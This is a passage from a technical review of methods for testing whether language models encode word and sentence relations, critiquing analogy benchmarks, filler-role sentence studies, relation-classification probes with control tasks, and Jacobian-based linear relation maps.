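Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that the models encode word forms almost perfectly linearly, and that relations are harder to encode when a word has several partners. But both results are largely due to the lists themselves.

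A one-to-one list can reach zero error even if the words are paired at random. This is possible when there are fewer pairs than entries in each vector and no word's vector is a weighted sum of the others on its side of the list. One half of $M$ can then map each query word to a different point, and the other half can map the listed answer to the negative of that point. The two cancel for every listed pair and for no other combination. GloVe vectors have 300 entries and the derivational relations average about 125 pairs, so a shuffled list could score zero too. The zeros therefore don't show that the models encode the relation.

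For some other lists, zero error is impossible in any model. Suppose the list links India to Hindi and English, and Britain to English only. Writing $M(x,y)$ for the result on a pair,

$$M(\text{Britain, Hindi}) = M(\text{Britain, English}) - M(\text{India, English}) + M(\text{India, Hindi}).$$

If the three true pairs on the right give zero, the false pair on the left must also give zero, which breaks the second condition. Any matrix that meets that condition must therefore have some error on the true pairs, whatever the vectors are. This is consistent with Nedumpozhimana and colleagues' report that India's link with English fits worse than its link with Hindi.

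Comparing models on the same list is more informative, but RoBERTa and ModernBERT vectors have at least 768 entries, and the extra entries may explain their slightly lower errors. A better test would fit $M$ to some of the pairs and measure the error on the rest, then repeat this with shuffled answers.

### Comparing the arrangement of two domains

Cowley and colleagues fit nothing at all. They ask whether two sets of concepts, such as states of water and temperatures in degrees Celsius, have the same internal arrangement, even if they lie far apart and point in different directions. Their procedure has five steps:

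1. Build a vector for each concept. For *boiling water*, average the hidden states over texts that feature it, subtract the average over texts that don't mention water, and scale the result to length 1. Each vector uses 72 prompts.
2. Subtract vectors within each domain, from colder to warmer. *Icy water* to *boiling water* is one such difference, and its counterpart is 1 °C to 100 °C. There are 49 in each domain.
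3. Calculate the cosine distance between every two differences in the same domain, which gives 1,176 distances for water and 1,176 for temperature.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances. This compares only their rank order, and equals 1 if the order is the same.
5. Shuffle which water word goes with which temperature, rebuild the list and calculate the correlation again, 5,000 times.

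This procedure avoids several of the problems above. It averages over whole texts, so no single token or prompt determines a vector, and it compares ranks, so an overall inflation of the cosines doesn't affect the result. The water texts contained no numerical temperatures and the temperature texts contained no water words, so the two sets can't agree just because their words appeared in the same sentences.

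At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2b, the correlation was 0.62. The shuffled versions averaged 0.31, and 95% of them were below 0.41. Matched differences had a mean cosine of 0.07, so the step from *icy water* to *boiling water* is nearly at right angles to the step from 1 °C to 100 °C. Cowley and colleagues call this second-order agreement, meaning that the relations among the concepts follow a similar pattern even though the concepts themselves don't share directions.

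The shuffled average isn't zero because many differences share an endpoint. For any three concepts A, B and C at equal distances from one another, the differences from A to C and from B to C have a cosine of 0.5, because they end at the same point. The differences from A to B and from B to C have a cosine of −0.5. Shuffling changes the labels but not which differences share an endpoint, so part of the pattern always matches. When Cowley and colleagues compared the concept vectors directly instead of their differences, the shuffled average was close to zero and the real correlation was 0.33. The correlation of 0.62 for differences should therefore be judged against the shuffled average of 0.31.

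The result held at all nine layers tested, and also in OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. Many of the temperature vectors didn't make the model write about the intended temperature when added to its states, but removing the weakest cases didn't change the conclusion.

Still, shuffling destroys the order of the temperatures as well as the pairing. Two scales might agree somewhat just because both run from low to high, even with no link between *boiling water* and 100 °C in particular. Repeating the comparison with plain numbers or years instead of temperatures would show how much of the agreement is specific to temperature.

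Cowley and colleagues also tested pairs of domains linked by metaphor, where most of the concepts have no such order. Words for war and argument, such as *attack* and *criticise*, agreed above the shuffled level at all four layers tested. Food and ideas did too, but the layer 10 result was no longer significant after the researchers removed one badly represented pair. Only 2 of 10 pairs of professions passed. The directions were again somewhat related. For size and importance at layer 10, matched differences had a cosine of 0.23, while 95% of shuffles stayed below 0.12.

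An offset test would miss most of the agreement between water and temperature. Adding the step from *icy water* to *boiling water* to the vector for 1 °C moves it in a direction almost unrelated to the one that leads to 100 °C. A linear relation map could still connect the two domains by rotation. If you draw the same triangle on two sheets of paper and turn one sheet, the matching sides are no longer parallel, but one rotation lines up all three corners. Agreement in rank order is weaker than an exact match, so it doesn't guarantee that one map would work for every pair.

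Cowley and colleagues note that their results don't show whether the model uses this arrangement. There is some evidence that models use their representations of cyclic relations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, finds that Llama represents the days of the week as a circle. An offset test would miss this circle for the same reason it would miss the circle of months. But Llama 3.1 8B can work out which day comes a given number of days later, and Goodfire traces this ability to a group of neurons in layer 18 that adds numbers represented as positions on circles.

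## Testing sentence representations

The tests described so far compare vectors for words or single concepts. Researchers have applied the same arithmetic to whole sentences, representing each sentence by the final token's hidden state, an average over tokens, or the output of an embedding model, which turns a text into one vector for search and comparison. A sentence can state who did what to whom, so its vector should contain more than a list of its words. Sentence analogies are a weak test of this, because a list of the words is often enough to solve them.

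### From word analogies to sentence analogies

In *Sentence Analogies*, Zhu and de Melo (2020) made most of their questions by putting words from the Google set into sentences. For capitals, they paired "I'm not sure if they can travel to Havana" with the same sentence with "Cuba" in place of "Havana". For nationalities, they paired "The man from Egypt tapped his cheek" with "The Egyptian man tapped his cheek". They used 3CosAdd and 3CosMul, as in word analogy tests, but searched for a sentence instead of a word.

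If a sentence vector is the average of its word vectors, a sentence analogy question about Havana and Cuba reduces to the word analogy, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. *Learning Universal Representations from Word to Sentence* (2020) makes this point about its own, similar questions. Even its grammar questions can depend on one word. Given "Pigs are bright", "Pigs are brighter than goats" and "The train is slow", the model has to rank a sentence with *slower* above one with *slowest*.

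Some sentence analogies don't even need good word vectors. Take these four sentences:

- A, the starting sentence: the doctor will see the patient
- B, with a new verb and object: the doctor will help the student
- C, which changes only the subject of B: the lawyer will help the student
- D, the expected answer: the lawyer will see the patient

The test computes A − B + C and should return D. Suppose a sentence vector is only the sum of its word vectors. *The*, *will* and *the* occur in all four sentences, so we can write their sum as $t$:

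$$\begin{aligned} A-B+C &= (t + doctor + see + patient)\\ &\quad - (t + doctor + help + student)\\ &\quad + (t + lawyer + help + student)\\ &= t + lawyer + see + patient = D \end{aligned}$$

The result is exactly D. Averaging instead of adding makes no difference, because all four sentences have six words. The result would be D even if the word vectors were random numbers, since the calculation only cancels the words that don't belong in D.

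But the sum doesn't encode who sees whom. "The patient will see the lawyer" has the same words as D, and therefore the same vector. The sum gets a perfect score if the candidates leave out this role-swapped sentence, but if they include it, it ties with D, and breaking ties at random would give the right answer half the time.

### Results from 2020 to 2024

Zhu and de Melo compared averaged GloVe vectors with the sentence encoders of the time. They also built questions from sentence pairs in which one sentence entails or negates the other. The table gives the share of questions that 3CosAdd answered correctly:

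| Sentence vector | Word-based questions, inputs excluded | Word-based questions, inputs allowed | Entailment | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| BERT-Large | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Sentence-BERT-Large | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

On the word-based questions, averaging beat all three transformers. A method that applies a discrete cosine transform to the word vectors scored highest, at 0.89. This method can record word order, but its best setting appears to have kept only the first coefficient, which is a rescaled sum of the word vectors and so ignores word order, as averaging does.

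The entailment and negation questions gave very different results because their candidates were harder to tell apart. Zhu and de Melo made distractors from each correct sentence by deleting, masking or reordering words, or by adding or removing *not*. Averaged GloVe did far worse than the 17% or so expected from choosing at random among the correct sentence and five distractors. Zhu and de Melo attribute its failure on entailment to the masked sentences. The reordered sentences also limit its accuracy, because averaging gives them exactly the same vector as the correct answer.

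The neighbour explanation also seems to account for Sentence-BERT's failure on negated sentences. In one question, the query sentence is "There is no boy hitting the football" and the correct answer is "A boy is hitting the football". The distractor "A boy is not hitting the football" means much the same as the query sentence, so a search that stays close to the query will tend to return it, especially if the model has learned to place sentences with similar meanings together.

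The reordered distractors test word order but not necessarily roles. For example, a model could reject "The football a boy is hitting" as ungrammatical without representing who hits what. A role-swapped distractor should be as grammatical and plausible as the correct answer. Occupations are useful for this because either person can plausibly fill either role, as in "The lawyer saw the patient" and "The patient saw the lawyer".

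*ANALOGICAL*, a benchmark by Wijesiriwardene, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2023), calls two sentences analogous if they have similar meanings, and scores models by how close the sentences' vectors are. It counts a sentence and a copy with 20% of its words reordered as analogous. Summing the word vectors would give both sentences the same vector and so the best possible score, a distance of zero, while a model whose vectors reflected the changed order would score worse.

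A later comparison of eight models uses the same measure. In *On the Relationship between Sentence Analogy Identification and Sentence Structure Encoding*, Wijesiriwardene, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2023) trained probes to recover the structure of each sentence, such as how many grammatical links separate two words. Models with better syntax scores also had better analogy scores, with a rank correlation of 0.95. For semantic structure, the correlation was 0.33 and not statistically significant (p = 0.42).

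The 0.95 correlation is not evidence that models use sentence structure to solve analogies. Three of the five sets behind the analogy score pair sentences with damaged copies of themselves, and no question tests whether a model can carry a relation from one pair to another. There are also only eight models, and another difference between them, such as how they were trained, could affect both scores.

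### The filler-role study

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test a theory of how a vector could keep track of roles. In a tensor product representation, each word is a filler, each position such as subject or object is a role, and both have vectors. Multiplying every entry of the filler by every entry of the role gives a grid of numbers, and the sentence is the sum of its grids. Zhang and McCoy assume that the model's vector $h$ is a linear transformation of this sum:

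$$h = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the filler and role vectors, and $\text{vec}$ turns the grid into one long list. If the subject role is (1,0) and the object role is (0,1), the subject's vector fills the first column and the object's fills the second, so swapping *lawyer* and *patient* changes the grid. If both roles had the same vector, the word vectors would be added together in the same column, and the swap would change nothing. The word sum is therefore a special case of this formula.

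The 29,645 sentences all have the form "the carpenter will see the magician" and cover every combination of 77 occupations in each position and five verbs. Zhang and McCoy took vectors from three embedding models, including ModernBERT, and three language models, including Qwen3-8B. For the language models, they used the final layer's state at the full stop. They fitted the filler vectors, role vectors and $W$ to 80% of the sentences. On held-out sentences, the formula explained 90–94% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors and 64–74% in the language models'.

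They built 44,468 analogies from the held-out sentences, about half of which change the subject and half the object. The doctor and lawyer quartet above is their illustration, although *patient* is not among their occupations. They ranked all 29,645 sentences by cosine similarity to A − B + C. In response to Linzen's criticism, they kept the input sentences among the candidates. The candidates therefore include the role-swapped version of every correct answer.

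They also made the analogies without using the vectors of B and C. According to the formula, the step from B to C is

$$C - B = W\,\text{vec}\big((f_{lawyer} - f_{doctor})\,r_{subject}^{\top}\big),$$

because everything else cancels. Applying this constructed step to A matched or beat the standard calculation in accuracy. In ModernBERT, the steps between sentences that differ in the same way had a mean cosine of 0.89 with each other and 0.94 with the constructed step.

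This is good evidence that changing a word moves the sentence vector in a predictable direction, but weaker evidence about roles. Zhang and McCoy don't report a word-sum baseline, which would score 100% apart from rounding errors. They define the rank of D as one plus the number of candidates with a strictly higher cosine, so D still ranks first when a word sum ties it with its role-swapped version.

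A transformer also processes word order, so it is unlikely to give D and its role-swapped version exactly the same score, and the role-swapped version does count against the model when it scores higher. But it is only one of 29,645 candidates. Another 156 differ from D in a single word, so most of the candidates close to D test whether the vector identifies the words. If a model's vectors had no consistent information about roles, D would beat its role-swapped version about half the time, and both would still be in the top two. Only the top-1 score can reveal this problem, and it is better to report how often D beats its role-swapped version.

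Zhang and McCoy got clearer evidence by training one probe to name the subject from the sentence vector and another to name the object. If a sentence vector is only the sum of its word vectors, a probe must give the same answer for a sentence and its role-swapped version, so it can be right for at most about 51% of the full set (slightly over half because some sentences name the same occupation twice). The subject probe reached 99.3% for ModernBERT and 99.9% for Qwen3-8B, and the object probe reached 96.5% and 99.9%, so these models' vectors contain more than a sum of words.

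In another experiment, they left seven occupations out of the subject position and seven others out of the object position during fitting. The formula still explained 95% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors for sentences with the missing combinations, compared with 97% for other test sentences. But a word sum would also generalise to new combinations, so measuring how much the separate roles contribute would require refitting the formula with a single role for subject and object.

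Zhang and McCoy also used constructed steps to edit a language model's states as it completed a prompt like "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". The edits had almost the same effects as copying in states from a prompt with a different subject. For OLMo-2-13B, the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.9998. But the right completion is the occupation in the first sentence that is missing from the second, so the model could find it without representing who sees whom.

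### Roles and word order

In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is always the second word and always performs the action. Even a perfectly accurate subject probe may therefore be detecting which occupation comes first, rather than who performs the action.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether four language models represent who performs and who receives an action, separately from syntax. They compared the similarity of sentence pairs in the models with people's judgements. People's judgements reflected these roles, but overall similarity in the models depended on syntax and not on the roles. They also found little evidence of role information in any subset of the hidden units, though some attention heads captured the roles regardless of syntax.

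The two studies are compatible. The first and second occupations may be easy to read from a vector even if sentences with the same roles don't have similar vectors, and the attention heads may track roles that have little influence on the overall vector. An analogy test based on cosine similarity would miss this information, so a low score wouldn't show that the model can't work out who did what to whom.

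### Designing a better sentence test

The word-sum baseline should use the same questions, candidates and scoring as the model. A tie with a wrong answer should count as half a point at most. Otherwise the baseline will look perfect and the test useless, even when the distractors are good. If the baseline scores close to the model, the test provides little evidence that the model encodes anything beyond the words in each sentence.

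Role-swapped distractors expose a word sum, but a vector that records which word stands in which position can pass them. The passive voice separates position from role. For "the lawyer will see the patient", the tester can compare two candidates:

- the patient will be seen by the lawyer
- the lawyer will be seen by the patient

Both sentences contain the same eight words, so adding up their word vectors gives the same result for each. If a vector recorded only the order of the occupations, it would be closer to the second sentence, which also puts *lawyer* first. A vector that represents the roles independently of syntax should be closer to the first.

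The next step is to remove most of the shared words. "The teacher will help the student" and "an instructor is assisting a pupil" have no words in common but describe the same roles. The candidates should also include "a pupil is assisting an instructor", because a model could otherwise find the right answer from similar word vectors alone. A model that relies on exact words would do badly, and one that captures the synonyms but not the roles would do no better than chance.

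Research on stories shows how much shared content can matter. *StoryAnalogy* (2023) scores pairs of stories for how similar their entities are and how similar their relations are, and measures analogy as the relation score divided by the entity score. Similarity between sentence embeddings tracked the two separate scores fairly well but their ratio poorly. This is partly due to the measure itself, since a similarity that rises with both scores won't closely follow their ratio. Still, embeddings that are good at finding similar texts may be poor at finding analogous ones. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) finds that analogous structure in stories with few shared words becomes easier to separate linearly in a language model's middle layers. Shared words can't explain that result, though related topics might.

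Finally, all the candidates need to have the same length. In Zhu and de Melo's comparative questions, "The second article was long" becomes "The second article was longer than the first article". The answer is nearly twice as long as the original and contains *than*, so a vector could lead to the right kind of sentence without representing the comparison. Their deletion distractors, by contrast, are shorter than the correct answer. Length also affects averaged vectors directly, because each word counts for less in a longer sentence. If only the correct answer and its main distractor match in length, the other candidates can still be ruled out by length.

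## Training a probe to recognise relations

The tests described so far start with a query and search for its partner. A relation-classification probe instead takes both words and classifies the relation between them. For example, it should label *dog* and *animal* as a word and its category, and *happy* and *sad* as opposites. Its input can be the two words' vectors, their offset, or a transformer's hidden states for a sentence that contains both words. Such a probe suits relations in which a word has many partners, because it doesn't have to pick one. But it may predict the right label from only one of the words.

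### How one word can give away the label

Much of the early work concerned hypernymy, the relation between a word (the hyponym, such as *dog*) and its category (the hypernym, such as *animal*). In a list of such pairs, *animal* appears with *cat*, *dog* and *pig*. A probe that learns to accept every pair containing *animal* will therefore score well, even though it would also accept *animal* and *table*.

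Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, credit Weeds and colleagues (2014) and Levy and colleagues (2015) with discovering that classifiers scored artificially high by memorising frequent category words. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy and colleagues split the vocabulary so that no word appeared in both training and testing.

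For a linear probe, the problem goes beyond memorised words. Given two separate word vectors $x$ and $y$, the probe computes a score

$$s(x,y) = u\cdot x + v\cdot y + c,$$

where $u$, $v$ and $c$ are learned. A probe on the offset $y-x$ is the special case $u=-v$. Each word contributes to the score independently, so

$$s(dog, animal) + s(chair, furniture) = s(dog, furniture) + s(chair, animal).$$

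Suppose the probe accepts any pair that scores above zero. If it accepts both true pairs, both sides of the equation are positive, so it must also accept at least one of the false pairs on the right. The probe can check whether one word looks like a member and the other like a category, but not whether the first belongs to the second. A non-linear probe can check this, and so can a linear probe on a hidden state in which the transformer has already combined the two words.

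### Controls on the pairs

Four controls change which words or pairs the probe sees:

| Control | What it can rule out | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same probe on one word only | One word is enough, if the full probe does much better | The two words each look suitable |
| Test on words absent from training | Memorised labels for particular words | Kinds of word, such as very general ones |
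| Reverse the pairs | Similarity, which is the same in both directions | Which of the two words is more general |
| Mismatch pairs within a relation, such as *dog* and *furniture* | Recognising only the classes of the words | Closeness, since *dog* is nearer to *animal* |

The last row requires another set of wrong pairs whose words are close but have a different relation, such as *dog* and *leash*.

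Vylomova and colleagues show how much the choice of wrong pairs matters. Their linear classifier sorted word2vec offsets into nine relations with an average F-score of 0.97. The F-score combines precision, the share of accepted pairs that are right, with recall, the share of right pairs that the classifier accepts. But every test pair belonged to one of the nine relations, so the classifier could have sorted many of them just by recognising kinds of words, such as past-tense verbs.

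They then trained a non-linear classifier for each relation and added random word pairs to the test. For wholes and parts, such as *airplane* and *cockpit*, precision was only 0.13, because the classifier accepted many pairs of unrelated nouns, such as *series* and *radio*. The past-tense classifier wrongly accepted the pair *turn* and *took*.

Adding reversed and mismatched pairs to the training data as wrong examples raised precision on whole-part pairs to 0.95, while recall fell from 0.96 to 0.84. For collective nouns, such as *army* and *ants*, precision rose from 0.43 to 0.97 but recall fell from 0.74 to 0.41. The original classifier had accepted pairs that merely included an animal, such as *plague* and *rats*. When Vylomova and colleagues also split the vocabulary, the retrained classifiers kept most of their precision as the number of random test pairs grew, but missed many more true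 pairs.

However, the mismatched pairs, such as *dog* and *furniture*, were only in the training data. The test used random pairs, which are easier to reject, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers check whether the two words match. The hypernym classifier had a precision of 0.95 even before retraining, but it could still have memorised category words, since few random pairs are likely to contain one. The test set needs to include mismatched pairs and score them separately, after removing any that happen to be true, such as *cat* and *animal*.

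### Control tasks and selectivity

Another approach is to measure how easily the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the probe to predict it. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. The comparison with the real task gives the probe's selectivity:

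$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, because the network could have memorised most of the labels. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

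Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

For relations, the tester could build a control task by giving each word that appears second in a pair a fixed, random relation label. Suppose there are five equally common labels, and 80% of the test pairs end in a word that also appeared in training. A probe that memorises every training label gets all of those pairs right and a fifth of the rest by chance, so its accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84%. If the same probe scores 85% on the real relations, its selectivity is 85 − 84 = 1 point. A smaller probe that scores 82% on the real task and 34% on the control has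 a selectivity of 48 points, so its result is more informative despite its lower accuracy.

If the training and test sets share no second words, every probe scores about 20% on the control task, which is chance, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. Control tasks are therefore most useful when the training and test words overlap.

High selectivity makes it less likely that a probe has memorised arbitrary labels, but a systematic shortcut may still explain its score. For example, a probe that recognises category words rather than the relation can be highly selective, because word vectors contain information about how general a word is but none about random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but this inference is too strong for relations.

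Low selectivity can mislead too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real ones. *Love* can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has one label, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that gets the model itself to produce the labels. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, which contradicts the paper's other results. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the representation, which avoids tuning the probe for selectivity.

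Random labels may be more useful when they are designed around a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Copying works more often with states from earlier steps, so a probe might detect only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that position still helps predict the label but nothing else does. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

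The equivalent for hypernyms would be to shuffle the labels among pairs with the same category word. Suppose *animal* appears with *dog* and *cat* as true pairs and with *table* and *tulip* as false ones. A probe that uses only *animal* would do equally well with the real and the shuffled labels. It would have to use the other word to do better with the real ones.

### Four relations in three transformers

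Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested synonymy, antonymy (opposites), hypernymy and hyponymy. They took 1,000 pairs for each relation from WordNet and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. After splitting the pairs so that no word appeared in both training and testing, they put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "A and B are connected". A linear probe read the average of the hidden states in the sentence and chose one of five labels, so chance was 20%. The table gives its accuracy averaged over layers:

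| Label | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 46% | 50% | 72% |
| Antonymy | 65% | 68% | 91% |
| Hypernymy | 50% | 52% | 66% |
| Hyponymy | 55% | 59% | 80% |
| Unrelated | 49% | 62% | 86% |

The best layer's accuracy was never more than 9 points above the average, and which layer was best varied between relations and models. At Llama's best layers, accuracy reached 98% for antonymy but only about 75% for hypernymy and synonymy.

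Diera and Scherp call the unrelated pairs a control, but they train the probe on these pairs as a fifth label. The rise from 49% to 86% therefore means that unrelated pairs are easier to recognise in the larger model, not that the probe became better at learning random labels. Only antonymy scores higher in GPT-2 and Llama. The probe may recognise unrelated pairs by closeness alone, since two random words such as *dog* and *table* seldom share a topic.

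Because the test words don't appear in training, the probe can't rely on memorised labels for particular words, the fault that Levy and colleagues found. But it could still learn that a very general second word suggests hypernymy. The averaged state makes this easy because it includes the states at each word, and the first word's state can't depend on the second. Diera and Scherp don't report training a probe on one word alone or using mismatched pairs such as *dog* and *furniture*. Without these checks, it is unclear how much of the accuracy depends on how the two words are related.

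Antonymy may also be easy to recognise because many of the opposites in WordNet are formed with a prefix, such as *happy* and *unhappy*, and a probe could learn to spot the prefix in words it has never seen. Scoring pairs without a prefix, such as *hot* and *cold*, separately would show whether it does.

Diera and Scherp reversed the word pairs, which turns hypernymy into hyponymy and vice versa. At Llama's best layers, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for the hypernym pairs and from 89% to 65% for the hyponym pairs. Similarity can't explain how the probe tells the two directions apart, but a probe that detects which word is more general would pass this test without detecting that a dog is an animal. Diera and Scherp interpret the larger drop as a sign that the models represent direction unevenly, but it could also come from the words, since the two lists contain different pairs.

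Diera and Scherp also compared average cosine similarities without the sentences. In GPT-2 and Llama, the averages became nearly the same for every kind of pair, and they conclude that similarity does not reveal the relations. But a large component shared by all the states would also make the averages nearly the same. The neighbour explanation is least plausible for telling synonyms from antonyms, because the words in both kinds of pair tend to be close together. It remains a serious possibility for the unrelated pairs.

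Finally, they looked for the parts of the hidden state that the probe relied on. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which here had 32,768 features. For each relation, they took the 256 features with the largest probe weights in Llama (296 in the smaller models) and set them to zero. In Llama, 62% of antonymy pairs lost their correct label, as did 41% of hyponymy pairs, 35% of hypernymy pairs and 24% of synonymy pairs. The share was at most 21% for any relation in Pythia and 14% in GPT-2. Adding the features to unrelated pairs also changed most predictions in Llama to the chosen relation. Altering the same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

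Diera and Scherp chose the features for their weight in the probe, so removing them should make the probe perform worse whether they represent hypernymy or just general words. The comparison with random features shows that the choice of features matters, but not what the features mean. Diera and Scherp measured only the probe's labels and make no claim about the model's output, since that would require a patching experiment.

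### Relations stated in a text

In ordinary text, the sentence often states the relation. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, had Llama and Qwen models fill in two names blanked out of a sentence. Just before the model produced the second name, a linear probe read what each attention head was copying to that position. With five training examples for each of five relations, the probe identified the relation up to 91% of the time.

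A probe given only what the attention heads copied from the last token of the first name was still about 65% accurate, well above the 20% expected by chance. This suggests that the name narrows down the relation, but the test doesn't isolate the name's effect because the model had already processed the rest of the sentence.

With sixteen relations, the average F-score was 67–72%. In Llama 3.1 8B, scores for individual relations ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for the constellation a star belongs to. Popovič and Färber noticed that the probe sometimes relied on words that merely tend to accompany a relation, such as *bridge* for "crosses". Only 5–8% of its errors clearly fitted such a shortcut, but shortcuts can also produce right answers, which this check doesn't cover. Sentences that mention a bridge but state a different relation would be a better test. Every sentence in the experiment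 stated one of the relations, so the results don't show whether the probe can recognise that none is present.

### Predicting the answer before the question

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, give the probe even less. It sees a hidden state from a text that doesn't specify the relation at all, and has to predict how the model would answer a question about that text. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B in three steps:

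1. Give the model a sentence $s$ with a question, such as which tense it is in, and record the probabilities of the permitted answers (*past*, *present* and *future*).
2. Give the model the sentence without the question and record the hidden state $f(s)$ at its end.
3. Train a linear probe to predict the probabilities from the first step using only the state from the second.

For each answer $y$, the probe learns a list of weights $w_y$ and a constant $b_y$, and predicts

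$$\hat p(y \mid s) = \frac{\exp(w_y\cdot f(s) + b_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(w_{y'}\cdot f(s)+b_{y'})}.$$

Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The probe therefore needs no correct answers, only the model's own. As a baseline, Valer and colleagues trained the same probe after shuffling the hidden states among the sentences. The table gives F-scores against the model's most likely answer, for sentences held out of training and hidden states from a middle layer:

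| Property | Possible answers | Llama | Llama, states shuffled | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Tense | 3 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Fact or opinion | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Truth | 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

The method worked well for tense and truth in both models. For language it worked much better in Llama, and for fact or opinion it worked only in Llama. Language and tense were easy to read in Llama's early layers, while the other two properties were easiest to read in the middle layers. Rewording the truth question to use *yes* and *no* or *valid* and *invalid* hardly affected the results for Llama.

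When a model gives almost the same answer to every sentence, its answers are easy to predict but tell us little. Valer and colleagues detect this with a collapse score, which is 1 if the model's probabilities are the same for every sentence and 0 if it is always certain and uses all the answers equally often. Gemma's collapse score was 0.91 on the fact-or-opinion task, so its result of 0.50 on that task is weak evidence about what its hidden states contain.

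The run that produced $f(s)$ contained no question, so the probe's successes show that information about the tense was available without the model being asked for it. The subject-property explanation predicts this. When the model answers normally, the question may still determine which of the available properties it outputs, but this probe doesn't test that step.

The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the answer. Llama was poor at telling fact from opinion, and the probe's predictions matched Llama's answers (0.88) much better than the correct ones (0.63). The sentences were in five languages. If Llama tended to label sentences in one language as opinions, a probe that detected the language could predict many of Llama's mistakes.

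The four properties are also simpler than a relation such as capital-of. Each belongs to a single sentence and has at most twenty values, which can all appear in training, so the probe never has to give an answer it hasn't seen. The properties also have different sets of answers, which makes it hard to check whether a probe is specific to its question, since a probe for tense can't name a language. One could instead ask two questions with the same permitted answers, such as whether a sentence is true and whether it is an opinion, both answered *yes* or *no*, and apply each probe to the other question to see whether the two had learned different properties.

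## Fitting a linear map for a relation and checking what it decodes

The probes of Valer and colleagues choose among at most twenty answers, all of which can appear in training. A linear relation map needs no list of answers because it predicts the model's final hidden state, which the model can decode into any token in its vocabulary. Hernandez and colleagues derive the map from the model's later layers instead of training it on answers. If the map works on new subjects, one simple formula describes much of what those layers do with a subject. But a map can return the right answer without selecting the attribute the prompt asks for, if that attribute is prominent in the subject's state.

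### Deriving the map

Let $s$ be the hidden state at the last token of *Miles Davis*, read at a middle layer. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the remaining layers turn this state into a final state $o$, which the model decodes as *trumpet*. Write $F$ for everything those layers do under this prompt, so that $o = F(s)$. $F$ is not linear, but close to any one example subject $s_i$ a linear approximation works:

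$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

The Jacobian $J_i$ is a table of how much each entry of the final state changes when one entry of the subject's state changes slightly. In GPT-J it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The approximation is exact at $s_i$ and stays accurate for other subjects only if $F$ is nearly linear across all of them.

Separating the part that depends on $s$ from the part that doesn't gives a matrix and a constant. Hernandez and colleagues average each over eight example subjects:

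$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i \qquad\quad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

The Jacobian for each example is computed with the other seven solved in the prompt, which makes the model more likely to continue with an instrument. The map for the relation is then $Ws + b$, and decoding its output gives a token for any new subject.

A linear regression fitted to the same eight subjects matched the model less often. This isn't surprising, since eight input-output pairs can determine a map in at most eight directions, whereas a Jacobian covers all 4,096. The Jacobian also depends on the prompt, because it describes what the layers do with a state when "plays the" follows it. The map therefore reflects how the model answers one question as well as what the subject's state contains.

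### Why the map needs scaling

The averaged Jacobian gets the direction of change roughly right but underestimates its size. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the underestimate to layer normalisation, which rescales hidden states to a standard size and so hides changes in scale. They correct for it by multiplying $Ws$ by a constant $\beta > 1$, which they set once for each model.

Rohweder and colleagues adjust the constant along with the matrix, which makes the effect of $\beta$ easier to see:

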